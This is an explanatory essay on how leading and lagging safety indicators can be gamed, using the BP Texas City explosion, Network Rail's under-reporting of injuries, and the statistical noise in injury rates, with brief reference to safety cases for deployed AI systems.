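# Whether leading or lagging safety indicators are easier to game

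## What leading and lagging indicators measure

A safety indicator is a number that an organisation tracks to judge how well it controls a danger. Safety specialists usually sort these numbers into two groups. Lagging indicators count failures and harm that have already occurred in operation, such as injuries, fires and leaks. Leading indicators measure the activities and conditions that should prevent such failures, such as the share of inspections that staff finish on time, and managers can read them before anyone gets hurt. Either kind can mislead, because people can often improve the number without improving safety. This matters to any organisation that has to show others it is safe, now including companies that deploy frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day). Much of the vocabulary comes from oil refining and chemicals, where one accident strongly influenced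 the debate.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons, which burst out of a vent stack. The resulting explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, the case page of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

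By the measure its managers watched most closely, the refinery had been doing well. This was the recordable injury rate, which the US workplace regulator, OSHA, defines as the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, at 2,000 hours each:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Before the explosion, Texas City's OSHA injury rate was a third of the industry average, according to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business. Three workers died at the site that year, but the OSHA rate doesn't count fatalities.

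Other numbers at the refinery were getting worse. Losses of containment (unplanned escapes of material from pipes and vessels) rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but, in the CSB's judgement, did not manage it. In August 2004 the site's process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City had caused $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, over 90 percent of the total for all BP's refineries.

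The bonus schemes rewarded low injury rates. Half of the workforce bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the formula was the injury rate. Senior managers had individual contracts that counted fatalities, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but not leaks or failing equipment. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) points out that the scheme seems to have driven the reported injury rate very low, even though safety made up so little of the bonus. He suggests that a bonus works partly as praise, so even a small one can direct attention.

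A BP vice president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

### Personal safety and process safety

The main problem with the injury rate was that it mostly reflected how well a company managed personal safety hazards, which cause most injuries. These hazards, such as falls, trips, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, have little to do with what a plant processes. Process safety concerns the processing itself, where a failure can release toxic or flammable material and kill many people at once. Hopkins notes that nobody in aviation would take an airline's rate of staff injuries as a sign of how safely it flies.

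Whether an event counts as a process safety event depends on its cause. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, gives the example of a worker who falls from a ladder beside a process unit. The fall counts if a chemical release caused it, but not merely because it happened near the unit.

After the explosion, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined safety at BP's American refineries. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to a panel statement that CBS News reported in January 2007.

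Both process safety and personal safety can have leading and lagging indicators. A refinery's count of leaks is a lagging indicator of process safety, and how promptly it audits the safety of its workshops is a leading indicator of personal safety. Texas City had both kinds of indicator for process safety. It counted losses of containment, and its process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and whether corrections called for by earlier reviews had been completed. By 2004 BP had tied no bonus to any of these indicators. A shortage of leading indicators is therefore a poor explanation of what went wrong, though many people came to that conclusion.

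### Two words with several meanings

The Baker panel's 2007 report criticised BP for relying on lagging, "after-the-fact" indicators of process safety instead of leading ones. Hopkins objects that this confuses the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between process and personal safety. He argues that days lost to injury were a poor guide to explosion risk mainly because they measured personal safety, rather than because they were lagging. He also notes that the most important indicator the panel wanted BP to adopt was a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging measures.

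The panel also used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. At one point it tied lagging indicators to harm, listing injuries, incidents and property damage, but its examples then included unexpected leaks and failures of critical alarms, which may harm nobody. "Lagging" might therefore cover any failure, although safety specialists do not normally apply the term to a breach of procedure or a process that strays outside its safe limits, and the panel never said which failures count. Elsewhere it distinguished the indicators by timing, saying that lagging ones prompt correction only after an accident and leading ones give feedback before it. Hopkins replies that a count of past leaks can be a good guide to how a safety system is performing now, provided leaks are frequent enough to yield a meaningful rate.

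The panel's most promising suggestion was to distinguish the indicators by how their data are collected. Lagging indicators come from reactive monitoring, which tracks unwanted events, and leading indicators come from active monitoring, which consists of planned inspection and testing. But Hopkins points out that the panel's examples of active monitoring all concerned whether the work had been done, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, and none concerned what the inspectors found.

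*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) produced with the Chemical Industries Association, starts from the psychologist James Reason's picture of accidents. In this picture, a plant has several barriers against disaster, each barrier has holes, and a major accident happens when the holes line up. HSE calls each barrier a "risk control system"; examples are inspection and maintenance, or the permits that staff need before dangerous work. HSE recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for each barrier. A leading indicator shows holes that staff find during routine checks, while a lagging indicator shows holes that they find after an incident or other adverse event, whether or not anyone was hurt. An indicator therefore leads or lags relative to a particular control. For example, an alarm that fails to sound when it is needed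 can be a lagging indicator for the alarm system, even if no liquid escapes and no accident follows.

### Three types of measure

Hopkins sorts HSE's indicators into three types, and he uses a safety alarm to tell them apart. Picture an alarm that should sound when the liquid in a distillation tower rises too high. (The tower at Texas City had a high-level switch, and CSB found that BP had not monitored its recurring malfunctions for trends.)

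- **Type A, activity measures**, show how much safety work staff have done: here, the proportion of alarm tests that technicians carried out on schedule.
- **Type B, test measures**, show how often a control fails when someone deliberately checks it: the proportion of alarms that stay silent during the test.
- **Type C, failure-in-use measures**, show how often a control fails, or harm occurs, in real operation: the number of alarms that stay silent when the liquid really is too high.

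Suppose a site has 200 alarms, each due for one test a year. Technicians test 190 of them on time and find 19 that do not work. Three alarms fail in use during the same year. The activity measure, the share of tests done on time, is 95 percent, which looks excellent. The test measure is a 10 percent failure rate, which looks too high for a critical alarm, and the failure-in-use measure is three. Another site could be behind on its tests even though all its alarms work. Managers can use the activity measure to see whether their information about the alarms is up to date, but not whether the alarms work.

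HSE does not consistently classify the test measure as leading or lagging. Its formal definition of a leading indicator covers holes that staff find during routine checks, so a failed test is leading, but the completion of tests is neither leading nor lagging. Yet a few lines earlier, HSE describes leading indicators as checks that key activities take place as intended, which fits type A much better. Hopkins shows that the guide's worked examples mostly treat both activity and test results as leading. For example, one suggested leading indicator is the percentage of critical equipment that performs to specification under test. But HSE also gives the number of critical alarms that fail "either in use or during testing" as an example of a lagging indicator.

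That last example has its own logic. HSE also describes leading indicators as measures of inputs, and says that lagging ones show when a control has not delivered the desired outcome. A dead alarm is a failed outcome whether a technician or an emergency exposes it, since the plant has been running without protection either way. Hopkins ends up with three readings of one guide:

| Type of measure | Alarm example | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Input or outcome |
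|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: activity | Tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B: test | Alarms that fail the test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C: failure in use | Alarms that fail in operation | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins thinks the labels matter little so long as a company measures how well its controls work, but he accepts the grouping in HSE's examples as reasonable. It is also the easiest grouping to use. Types A and B are leading, because staff can collect them before any harm occurs, and type C is lagging. However, this puts two very different measures under "leading". The share of alarm tests done on time can change independently of the share of alarms that fail them, and making each figure look better would require a different method. Any claim that leading indicators as a class are easy or hard to distort therefore needs to specify the type.

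The American oil industry has tried to avoid a two-way split between leading and lagging indicators by using a scale. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010, after the Baker panel and CSB had both called for better industry-wide measures. The document arranges process safety indicators in four tiers, drawn as a triangle with the most serious events at the top. CCPS follows the 2016 edition.

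Tier 1 covers losses of containment with serious consequences. A release counts if it causes a death, an injury that keeps an employee off work, an officially declared community evacuation, or a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000 directly. A release that exceeds a set quantity within an hour also counts, whatever its consequences. Tier 2 has lower thresholds, such as a recordable injury or fire damage between $2,500 and $100,000. Tier 3 covers near misses and other challenges to the layers of protection. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management system performance, using sources such as audits, management reviews and field observations.

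The three types map onto this scale only roughly. Tiers 1 and 2 contain only type C measures. An alarm that fails in use belongs in one of these tiers if a large enough release follows, and otherwise most naturally in Tier 3 as a near miss. Tests completed on schedule belong in Tier 4. An alarm that fails its test fits Tier 3 best, because it exposes a gap in a layer of protection, but this classification is less certain. CCPS draws no definite line between Tiers 3 and 4, and treats the choice between "leading" and "lagging" at that level as dependent on the maturity of a company's safety programme. The type of measure that didn't fit clearly into HSE's definitions is therefore also hard to classify in the American scheme.

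### Gaming

Gaming means improving an indicator without improving the safety it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

CCPS asks for indicators that are "independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome". This is hard to achieve once pay, promotion or permission to operate depends on the result. Hopkins warns that any such consequence gives people a reason to manage the number instead of the danger, and he considers activity measures especially vulnerable to this.

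Records from Texas City show how difficult it can be to recognise gaming from the figures alone. Until 2003, the site's bonus formula included the closure rate for process safety action items. In 2002, staff closed 95 percent of them. BP then removed the measure from the formula, and by 2004 the rate was 79 percent, against a target of 90. The CSB reports that the site's process safety manager linked the fall to this change. The bonus may have led to real repairs, which slowed once closures no longer counted toward it, or it may have led to hasty closures, in which case the later figure was more accurate. The percentages fit both explanations, and only an inspection of the closed items could show which is right.

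Firmer evidence shows that the paperwork did not match what staff did. CSB found that staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without completing them, and that someone had marked an out-of-date version of the procedure as current. A count of completed checklists would have included all of these.

The record of incidents was also incomplete. The site's 2005 business plan listed among its key risks that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of eight earlier incidents in the vent system involved in the explosion, three were missing from BP's databases, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. Under-reporting of this kind lowers the count whether or not it is gaming. People also miss events or misjudge what counts, and five of the eight incidents were recorded as environmental releases.

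### Safety cases and their indicators

Besides helping managers run a site, an indicator can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim ("this tower is safe to operate") into narrower ones ("the operators will know if the level is too high", "the alarm will sound if they miss it") and attaches evidence to each. Operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical sites write a similar document, called a safety report, and HSE wants people who know the report on the team that chooses a site's indicators.

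A safety performance indicator is a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in a safety case, that shows whether the claim still holds. For the claim that the alarm will sound, the indicator might be the proportion of alarms that fail a monthly test, with a limit of 1 percent. If more than 1 percent fail, the operator has lost part of the argument for running the plant and must repair the alarms, restrict operation or find other grounds for the claim. Unlike an ordinary dashboard statistic, the indicator has a threshold that commits the operator in advance to what would count against the case. An activity measure can also be used in a safety case, but it supports a different claim. Doing the tests on schedule shows that the evidence about the alarms is recent, but not whether the alarms work.

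A safety case needs such indicators after deployment because much of it is written before the system is in full use. It therefore relies on assumptions that controls will keep working and that people will roughly follow procedures. HSE observes that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that the failures discovered after a major accident often surprise senior managers who had believed their controls were working. A deployed AI system is hardly more stable than a refinery, because developers update the model and users give it tasks that nobody tested.

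The hazard analysis at Texas City made an assumption of this kind when it dismissed overfilling the distillation tower as not a credible scenario. In the five years before the explosion, according to the CSB, the liquid rose above the range of the level transmitter in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computer history recorded these deviations, but operators did not report them, managers did not review them, and no indicator connected them to the assumption they undermined.

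## Why accident counts are noisy and easy to understate

Accident counts are appealing as evidence of safety because they record actual accidents. But serious accidents are rare, so the count varies a good deal by chance, and it includes only accidents that somebody reports. Each problem makes the other worse. When the numbers are small, it is hard to tell whether a low count reflects safety, luck or underreporting.

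### How much of an injury rate is chance

The injury rate that reassured managers at Texas City is still the main safety measure in much of American industry, where it is usually called the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). An injury or illness is recordable if it comes from work and leads to medical treatment beyond first aid, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Each case counts the same, whether it is a cut that needs four stitches or an amputation. A TRIR of 1.4 means 1.4 recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is a year's work for 100 people.

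Companies use TRIR to choose contractors, judge managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked, and they often quote it to two decimal places. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, asked whether the number is precise enough for these uses. Their model treats every hour of work as a separate trial with the same tiny chance of an injury. With a great many trials and a tiny chance in each, the number of injuries in a period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If a company can expect λ injuries in the period, the probability of exactly N is

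P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

where e is about 2.718 and N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Take a firm of 100 people that averages one injury a year. It has a 37 percent chance of a year with no injuries, a 37 percent chance of one, an 18 percent chance of two and an 8 percent chance of three or more. Its TRIR can go from 0 to 2.00 and back while nothing about its safety changes.

In practice a company knows its count and wants to know the underlying rate, so the calculation has to run the other way. Hallowell and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, which is a range built by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. For events as rare as injuries, the formula simplifies to

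range for the expected count = x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

where x is the number of injuries that occurred. One of their hypothetical firms, Company B, has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours. The formula gives a range of 3.4 to 14.5 expected injuries, and scaling this to 200,000 hours gives a TRIR between 0.69 and 2.95. Company C is larger, with 24 injuries in 6,000,000 hours, and its interval runs from 0.54 to 1.19.

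| Injuries | Hours worked | TRIR | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.00 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2.00 | 0.55 to 7.29 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 7 (Company B) | 980,000 | 1.43 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| 24 (Company C) | 6,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company B's recorded injury rate is nearly twice Company C's, but the data do not show that the firms' underlying rates differ. Company B worked 14 percent of the combined hours, and if the two firms had the same underlying rate, it would still have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13 percent of the time. Most of Company C's interval also lies inside Company B's, although this is only a rough guide because two rates can differ detectably even when their intervals overlap. A client who picked Company C based on these figures might well be picking the luckier firm.

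Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company needs about 300 million hours of work to estimate a TRIR of 1.00 to within 0.05. That is a year's work for 150,000 people, and would include about 1,500 injuries.

The paper goes further and concludes that comparing companies by TRIR is invalid "in nearly every practical circumstance". The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, because TRIR can still distinguish large firms whose rates are far enough apart. A firm with 60 injuries in 6,000,000 hours would have an interval of 1.55 to 2.57, which lies wholly above Company C's, so chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. However, the Poisson model probably understates the noise, because it assumes that injuries happen independently. One explosion at Texas City injured 180 people, and counts that cluster like this vary more than the model predicts.

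The paper also analyzes real injury records, but one figure looks wrong. It describes "over 3 trillion" hours of work over 17 years at ten construction companies, which would be about 90 million full-time workers at 2,000 hours a year each. The peer-reviewed version, which has the same title (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), repeats the figure as 3.26 trillion. Billions would make more sense, since 3.26 billion hours comes to about 96,000 workers. Anyone can recompute the intervals above from the counts and the hours without using this dataset. The paper's other findings depend on it, including the claim that TRIR has no discernible association with deaths, so they deserve more caution until someone explains the number.

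### What a clean record can show

The most flattering accident count is zero, and there is a simple rule for how much a zero is worth. Suppose nothing has gone wrong in n exposures, where an exposure might be an hour worked, a start-up of a distillation tower or a session with an AI system. If the chance of an accident is p each time, the chance of n clean exposures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run satisfies

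(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero events in n exposures therefore leaves a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the chance of an event.

For the firm of 100 people, a year without a recordable injury rules out a TRIR above about 3. That is weak reassurance, since Company B had seven injuries and a rate of only 1.43. The rule provides even less reassurance about disasters. If a refinery has started up a unit 100 times without an explosion, it has shown only that the risk per start-up is probably below 3 percent. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 start-ups without an explosion, under unchanged conditions.

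The rule also assumes that every event is recorded. If each event has only a 60 percent chance of being recorded, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. A company that doesn't know its reporting rate can't calculate the correct bound.

### How rarity hides missing reports

Suppose that 40 percent of injury reports are missing. If the missing cases are a random selection, the remaining counts still follow a Poisson distribution with a lower average, so no one can detect the loss from the shape of the data.

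If 40 percent of injuries go unreported at a site that should expect 3 a year, the expected recorded count drops to 1.8, and the chance of a year with no recorded injuries rises from 5 percent to 17 percent. A manager who sees a clean year has no reason to be suspicious, because clean years also happen when every injury is reported. Even with full reporting, the site would record one injury or none in 20 percent of years.

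More years of data help, but slowly. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss with a standard statistical test, the site would need records covering about 33 expected injuries, which would take 11 years at 3 a year. The work, workforce and equipment would have to stay much the same throughout, or the comparison would mean little.

Suppose a company should expect 300 injuries a year and records 180. Random variation would normally move a count of that size by about 17 either way (the square root of 300). The shortfall of 120 is about seven times that, which is too large to be luck. So a large organisation has a real chance of detecting suppression that would be invisible at any one of its sites.

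To recognize the undercount, somebody has to know that the right number was 300. From the record alone, a fall from 300 to 180 looks like a large improvement in safety. The analyst needs a baseline from elsewhere, such as a comparable company, a period before the pressure began, or a second kind of record that is harder to suppress.

The usual remedy for small numbers is to count less serious events, because there are more of them. Less serious events are also easier to understate. A death is hard to conceal, but whether a sprained back kept someone from normal duties for three days or four is often a matter of judgement, and the person judging may have an interest in the answer. The best-documented example comes from Britain's railways.

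### The missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail runs Britain's railway infrastructure. By early 2011 it had about 35,000 staff, and roughly 65,500 more people worked on its projects for contractors. British reporting regulations, known as RIDDOR, required employers to report two main grades of injury. "Major" injuries included most broken bones, amputations and hospital stays of more than 24 hours. "Lost-time" injuries were less serious, but left someone unable to do the full range of their normal duties for more than three days. Network Rail calculated its accident frequency rate by adding up deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries and dividing the total by hours worked.

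That rate had been falling for years. In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation told Network Rail that it was worried about the mix of injuries the company was recording. A workforce normally suffers several lesser injuries for each serious one, but Network Rail was recording about one lost-time injury for each major injury. After the union Unite took up the matter, the company's chairman agreed to an outside investigation by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body.

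RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) drew on 81 interviews of one to two hours each, with people from the acting chief executive down to track workers. The reviewers also compared accident databases, read company documents and tested their findings on a panel from the company, its contractors, the unions and the regulator. They set up a confidential phone line, which produced 36 usable contacts, 31 of them from people who believed injuries were going unreported. The callers were not a random sample, and RSSB does not treat them as one. Some line managers had deliberately kept the leaflet about the phone line from their staff.

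RSSB estimated the number of unreported injuries from the ratio of lost-time to major injuries. The table gives this ratio for the two parts of Network Rail where injuries went unreported, after the company had corrected its records as far as it could. Maintenance mostly used the company's own staff, while Infrastructure Projects relied mainly on contractors.

| Period | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
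|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Part of 2010/11, after new briefings | 2.9 | 2.5 |

RSSB judged that this kind of work should produce 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for each major one. On that basis, 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in the two functions went unreported over five years, while staff recorded 854. The unreported injuries were 37 to 42 percent of the estimated total in those functions, and the equivalent share across the whole company was 27 to 34 percent. About 80 percent of the unreported injuries were in Infrastructure Projects.

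The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The recorded ratio in construction was only about 2 to 1, and rough arithmetic suggests that using it would halve the estimated number of missing injuries. RSSB used a higher ratio for two reasons. HSE had found that most industries under-report their less serious injuries, so construction's recorded ratio was probably too low, and Network Rail's own ratio had been between 2.6 and 4.5 in the three years before 2004/05. The figure of 500 to 600 is still an inference. When Network Rail went back through five years of records, it found only 76 more lost-time injuries. The company said the old records held too little information to identify others, and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved.

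The change after the regulator intervened is more persuasive than the ratio. In 2010 Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on what RIDDOR required. Over the next six four-week reporting periods, they recorded 801 minor injuries of all kinds, close to the 835 in the same periods a year earlier. But the number they classed as reportable lost-time injuries rose from 32 to 82. Chance could not plausibly explain a rise that large, and it's hard to see why the work would suddenly have become more dangerous in just this one respect. Much of the earlier decline must have come from how people classified injuries.

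Directors attributed the fall in reportable lesser injuries to better gloves and a ban on Stanley knives for jobs such as stripping cables, but the injury data didn't fit this explanation. Such measures could well prevent lesser injuries without preventing major ones. However, better gloves should also have reduced minor injuries below the reporting threshold, and these rose from about 14 to about 18 for each major injury between 2005/06 and 2009/10. Only injuries that were reportable but not major had fallen sharply. The regulator mentioned the falling ratio of these injuries to major ones in papers covering 2007/08 and 2008/09 but didn't ask for any action, and Network Rail did not track it.

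### League tables, contracts and bonuses

Some of the under-reporting was accidental. Some managers did not realise that an injured person who came back on light duties might still count as a lost-time case, and they had to enter only the number of days lost on the reporting form. RSSB nevertheless concluded, mainly from interviews, that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, meaning that people knew an injury should be reported and did not report it.

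In October 2007, the Maintenance function began ranking its 40 delivery units in a safety league table. Under the 2008/09 rules, a unit gained 5 points for reporting an accident with no lost time and lost 50 for a reportable lost-time injury, so how a single injury was classified could change its score by 55 points. A unit could win those points back with a good accident report. It could lose more through a separate scheme, the Safety 365 Challenge, which awarded certificates, branded fleeces and mugs for long runs without a reportable accident. The certificates also earned league points. Under the next year's rules, an average unit of 430 people would lose 4,300 points if a lost-time injury deprived it of its 365-day certificate.

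The managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance. After a reportable accident, the injured person's section manager had to travel to London to see him. These meetings seem to have been general group discussions of safety, but managers expected a reprimand, and some didn't want to make the trip anyway. One interviewee had noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to how long he was likely to be off work.

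The effect of the scoring rules is easy to overstate. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without the points for reportable accidents and certificates, no unit moved by more than nine places. Visits by senior managers to work sites counted for far more, making up about 40 percent of the average score. But many staff didn't understand the table and believed that accidents mattered most. Frontline workers told RSSB that the table would not stop them reporting an injury. They worried more about losing overtime, getting bad shifts, or being marked out for redundancy in the next reorganisation.

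League tables also can't explain most of the problem, because they did not apply to Infrastructure Projects, where the pressure came through contracts. Network Rail began monitoring contractors' accident rates in 2004/05, and in 2006 it suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work over safety concerns that included its accident rate. Many in the industry concluded that reporting accidents could lose a firm work, and some believed Carillion had suffered partly for being honest. One contractor said a route director would ring on Monday morning to yell at the managing director if there had been a reportable accident over the weekend.

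Low injury counts strengthened contractors' incentive to underreport. A contractor might have no reportable injuries in a year, or one or two, so a single case could push it well past its target. With so few cases, the accident rate was a poor measure of how safe a contractor was, but contractors knew that Network Rail still judged them by it.

Individual workers could have a more direct reason not to report an accident. As much as 80 percent of contract work was done by people on zero-hours contracts, who had no guaranteed shifts. After an accident, everyone nearby might be sent for drug and alcohol tests and then wait up to ten days for the results without pay. Some firms had an unwritten policy of not reporting, and some paid injured workers to come back on light duties so that the absence would not reach the threshold. RSSB also found that people had sometimes shifted hours of work between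 projects, which lowers the accident rate of the project that gains hours, even though every accident stays in the record.

The dates fit this account reasonably well. The ratio was already low in Infrastructure Projects in 2005/06, soon after contractors came under scrutiny, and it fell in Maintenance mainly after the league table was introduced. Timing alone can't establish the cause, because Network Rail made other changes in the same years, including repeated reorganisations and a tougher policy on absence. RSSB blamed numerical targets combined with a culture in which people were afraid to report, and argued that the same targets might have worked in a more open company.

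Bonuses turned out to matter less than Texas City might suggest. No Network Rail bonus scheme directly targeted the accident rate, but a pay committee could choose to take safety into account in directors' bonuses, and the accident rate or league table score fed into some managers' performance ratings. RSSB did not believe that this indirect connection had been "a significant driver" of under-reporting. On the day the review came out, Network Rail (2011) announced that it had found "no link" between under-reporting and executive bonuses, which is a stronger claim than the review makes. The review also did not examine contractors' bonus schemes in depth, although one interviewee described a company bonus that fell by 10 to 15 percent after a single reportable accident.

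RSSB recommended removing the remaining links between accident rates and pay. It also told Network Rail to stop using the accident rate as a target but keep monitoring it, and to have independent people audit the data. Network Rail had not routinely tested whether changes in the figures were statistically significant, and RSSB recommended that it do so.

The review also offers a measure of how much the missing injuries mattered. Alongside the accident rate, Network Rail used an index that weighted injuries by severity, so that 10 major injuries or 200 lost-time injuries counted the same as one death. Correct reporting of lost-time injuries would have raised the 2009/10 index by only about 5.5 percent. An index of this kind is much harder to move by reclassifying sprains, but it depends heavily on deaths and major injuries, which are the rarest events and so the most subject to chance. (Nor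 were the major injuries themselves beyond dispute. Network Rail's internal safety reports had missed 75 of them in five years, mostly, the company believed, through misclassification and poor checks between databases.)

### How widespread the problem is

Network Rail was probably not unusual, since HSE considered it likely that most industries under-report their lesser injuries. Incentives to keep the recorded rate low also remain common. Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025), in *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, surveyed 72 member companies of the Construction Safety Research Alliance, the group that published the work on the invalidity of TRIR. A third of the companies (24) tied someone's pay to safety metrics, and 21 of those 24 used TRIR. The people whose pay was affected were mostly managers. Since these companies support a group that has campaigned against relying on TRIR,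 tying pay to it may well be more common elsewhere in the industry.

Some of the companies that tied pay to low injury rates reported that frontline workers became reluctant to report injuries when their leaders' pay was at stake, and that managers tried to get cases downgraded below the recordable threshold. Another 45 companies tracked injury rates without tying pay to them, but some of these still used safety metrics in bids and to qualify contractors. That kind of pressure seems to have caused most of the underreporting at Network Rail, and taking injury rates out of the bonus formula would not remove it.

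Oguz Erkal and colleagues also studied what happens when companies rely less on TRIR, using records from 29 companies covering 2.43 billion hours of work between 2018 and 2024. During that time, 13 of the companies began to give TRIR less weight and consider other measures. The researchers compared the change in injury rates at these companies with the change at the other 16. After the switch, recorded TRIR rose by an average of 0.35, about 30 percent above its earlier level of 1.16, and the gap widened with time. The researchers think people had started to report injuries they would previously have kept quiet about, but they describe the result as a correlation.

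Their explanation is plausible, and it matches what happened at Network Rail when the regulator stepped in. But the same report also analyzes companies that adopted the Energy Wheel, a visual aid for spotting hazards. Recorded TRIR there fell by 43 percent, which the researchers attribute to better recognition of hazards. So they read a rise in the rate as more honest reporting and a fall as fewer injuries. Both readings may be right, but the injury rate alone cannot confirm either, because more injuries would also have raised the first figure, and less reporting would also have lowered the second. Testing these readings would require a separate record of injuries that the companies' reporting habits do not affect, such as clinic visits.

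## How activity targets are met without better control

Companies that stop trusting injury rates often count safety work instead. Among the 72 companies that Oguz Erkal and colleagues surveyed, the most popular alternative to injury rates was counting inspections, training sessions, observations or audits, which 34 companies did. These counts avoid the two main problems with accident counts, because even a small site does plenty of safety work and nobody has to report an injury. But the counts rise with the amount of work, whether or not the work makes anything safer.

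### Trading quality for quantity

How well a company controls its hazards depends on how much safety work its staff do and how well they do it. Most companies track the amount of work because it is easy to count, whereas judging quality takes someone who understands the job and has time to look. A target, ranking or bonus then gives staff a reason to raise the count. If they get no extra hours, they have to spend less time on each task, so the quality falls and hazards may end up less well controlled than before.

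Hopkins gives two examples in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the first of which is training. A manager scored on how many people complete a course can raise that number by making the course shorter. A trainer with 20 days could teach ten two-day courses or 40 half-day ones. With 12 people in each class, the shorter course raises the number of trained staff from 120 to 480, but each person gets a quarter of the teaching. Nobody has to lie to achieve this, which is one reason Hopkins distrusts such measures.

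His second example is the closure of audit actions, the corrections that auditors tell staff to make. As with the action items at Texas City, the closure rate can rise because the company puts more resources into the corrections or because staff make weaker ones.

Suppose auditors at a plant raise 100 actions a year, each for a different hazard, and maintenance staff have 700 hours to deal with them. A proper repair, such as fitting and testing a machine guard, removes the hazard and takes 10 hours. A weak fix, such as putting up a warning sign and briefing the crew, takes 3 hours but does not remove the hazard. In the first year staff make only proper repairs, so they close 70 actions. The plant manager then sets a target of closing 98 percent of actions but provides no more hours.

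| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper repairs | 70 | 58 |
| Weak fixes | 0 | 40 |
| Closure rate | 70% | 98% |
| Hazards remaining | 30 | 42 |
| Remaining hazards still on the open list | 30 | 2 |

The number of proper repairs comes from a simple formula:

proper repairs = (H − w × C) ÷ (r − w)

where H is the hours available, C is the number of actions closed, and r and w are the hours that a proper repair and a weak fix take. Each extra closure costs w ÷ (r − w) proper repairs, which here is three-sevenths of one, so 28 extra closures cost 12 repairs. That is the best the staff can do. If they used weak fixes more often than the target forced them to, even more hazards would remain.

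The bottom row of the table may matter more than the 12 lost repairs. In the first year, managers could see from the open list where all 30 remaining hazards were. In the second year, 40 of the 42 remaining hazards had dropped off the list and were recorded as dealt with.

The example makes the harsh assumption that a weak fix achieves nothing. If each weak fix removed 30 percent of its hazard's risk, the target would have made no difference to the plant's safety, and if each removed more, the target would have made the plant safer. To reach 98 percent with proper repairs alone, the staff would need 980 hours, 40 percent more than they had. A manager who sees the closure rate jump should therefore ask where the extra hours came from. Hopkins similarly advises managers who see low scores to find out first why the work is behind. He says staff may lack the resources to do it properly, in which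 case punishing them is bound to backfire.

### Courses attended and actions closed

Shortened courses would matter less if companies also checked what people had learned, but many seem not to. In *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, Travers (2016) reports that the most common measure of staff competence he sees is the number of people who have attended a particular course. This is his impression and not the result of a systematic survey, but he helped write HSE's guide to process safety indicators and has worked on the subject for more than 15 years.

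Travers would prefer an assessor to watch each person carry out a sample of safety-critical tasks at least once a year, and to question them about what could go wrong. A cheaper method is to check logs and maintenance databases for completed work, but he points out that these records show what somebody typed in, which may differ from how they did the job. He still considers it much more useful to know that staff finished critical inspections on time than how many attended a course. He favours the activity measures closest to the equipment that contains dangerous material, and ranks outstanding audit actions, safety tours and toolbox talks (short safety briefings for a work crew) last.

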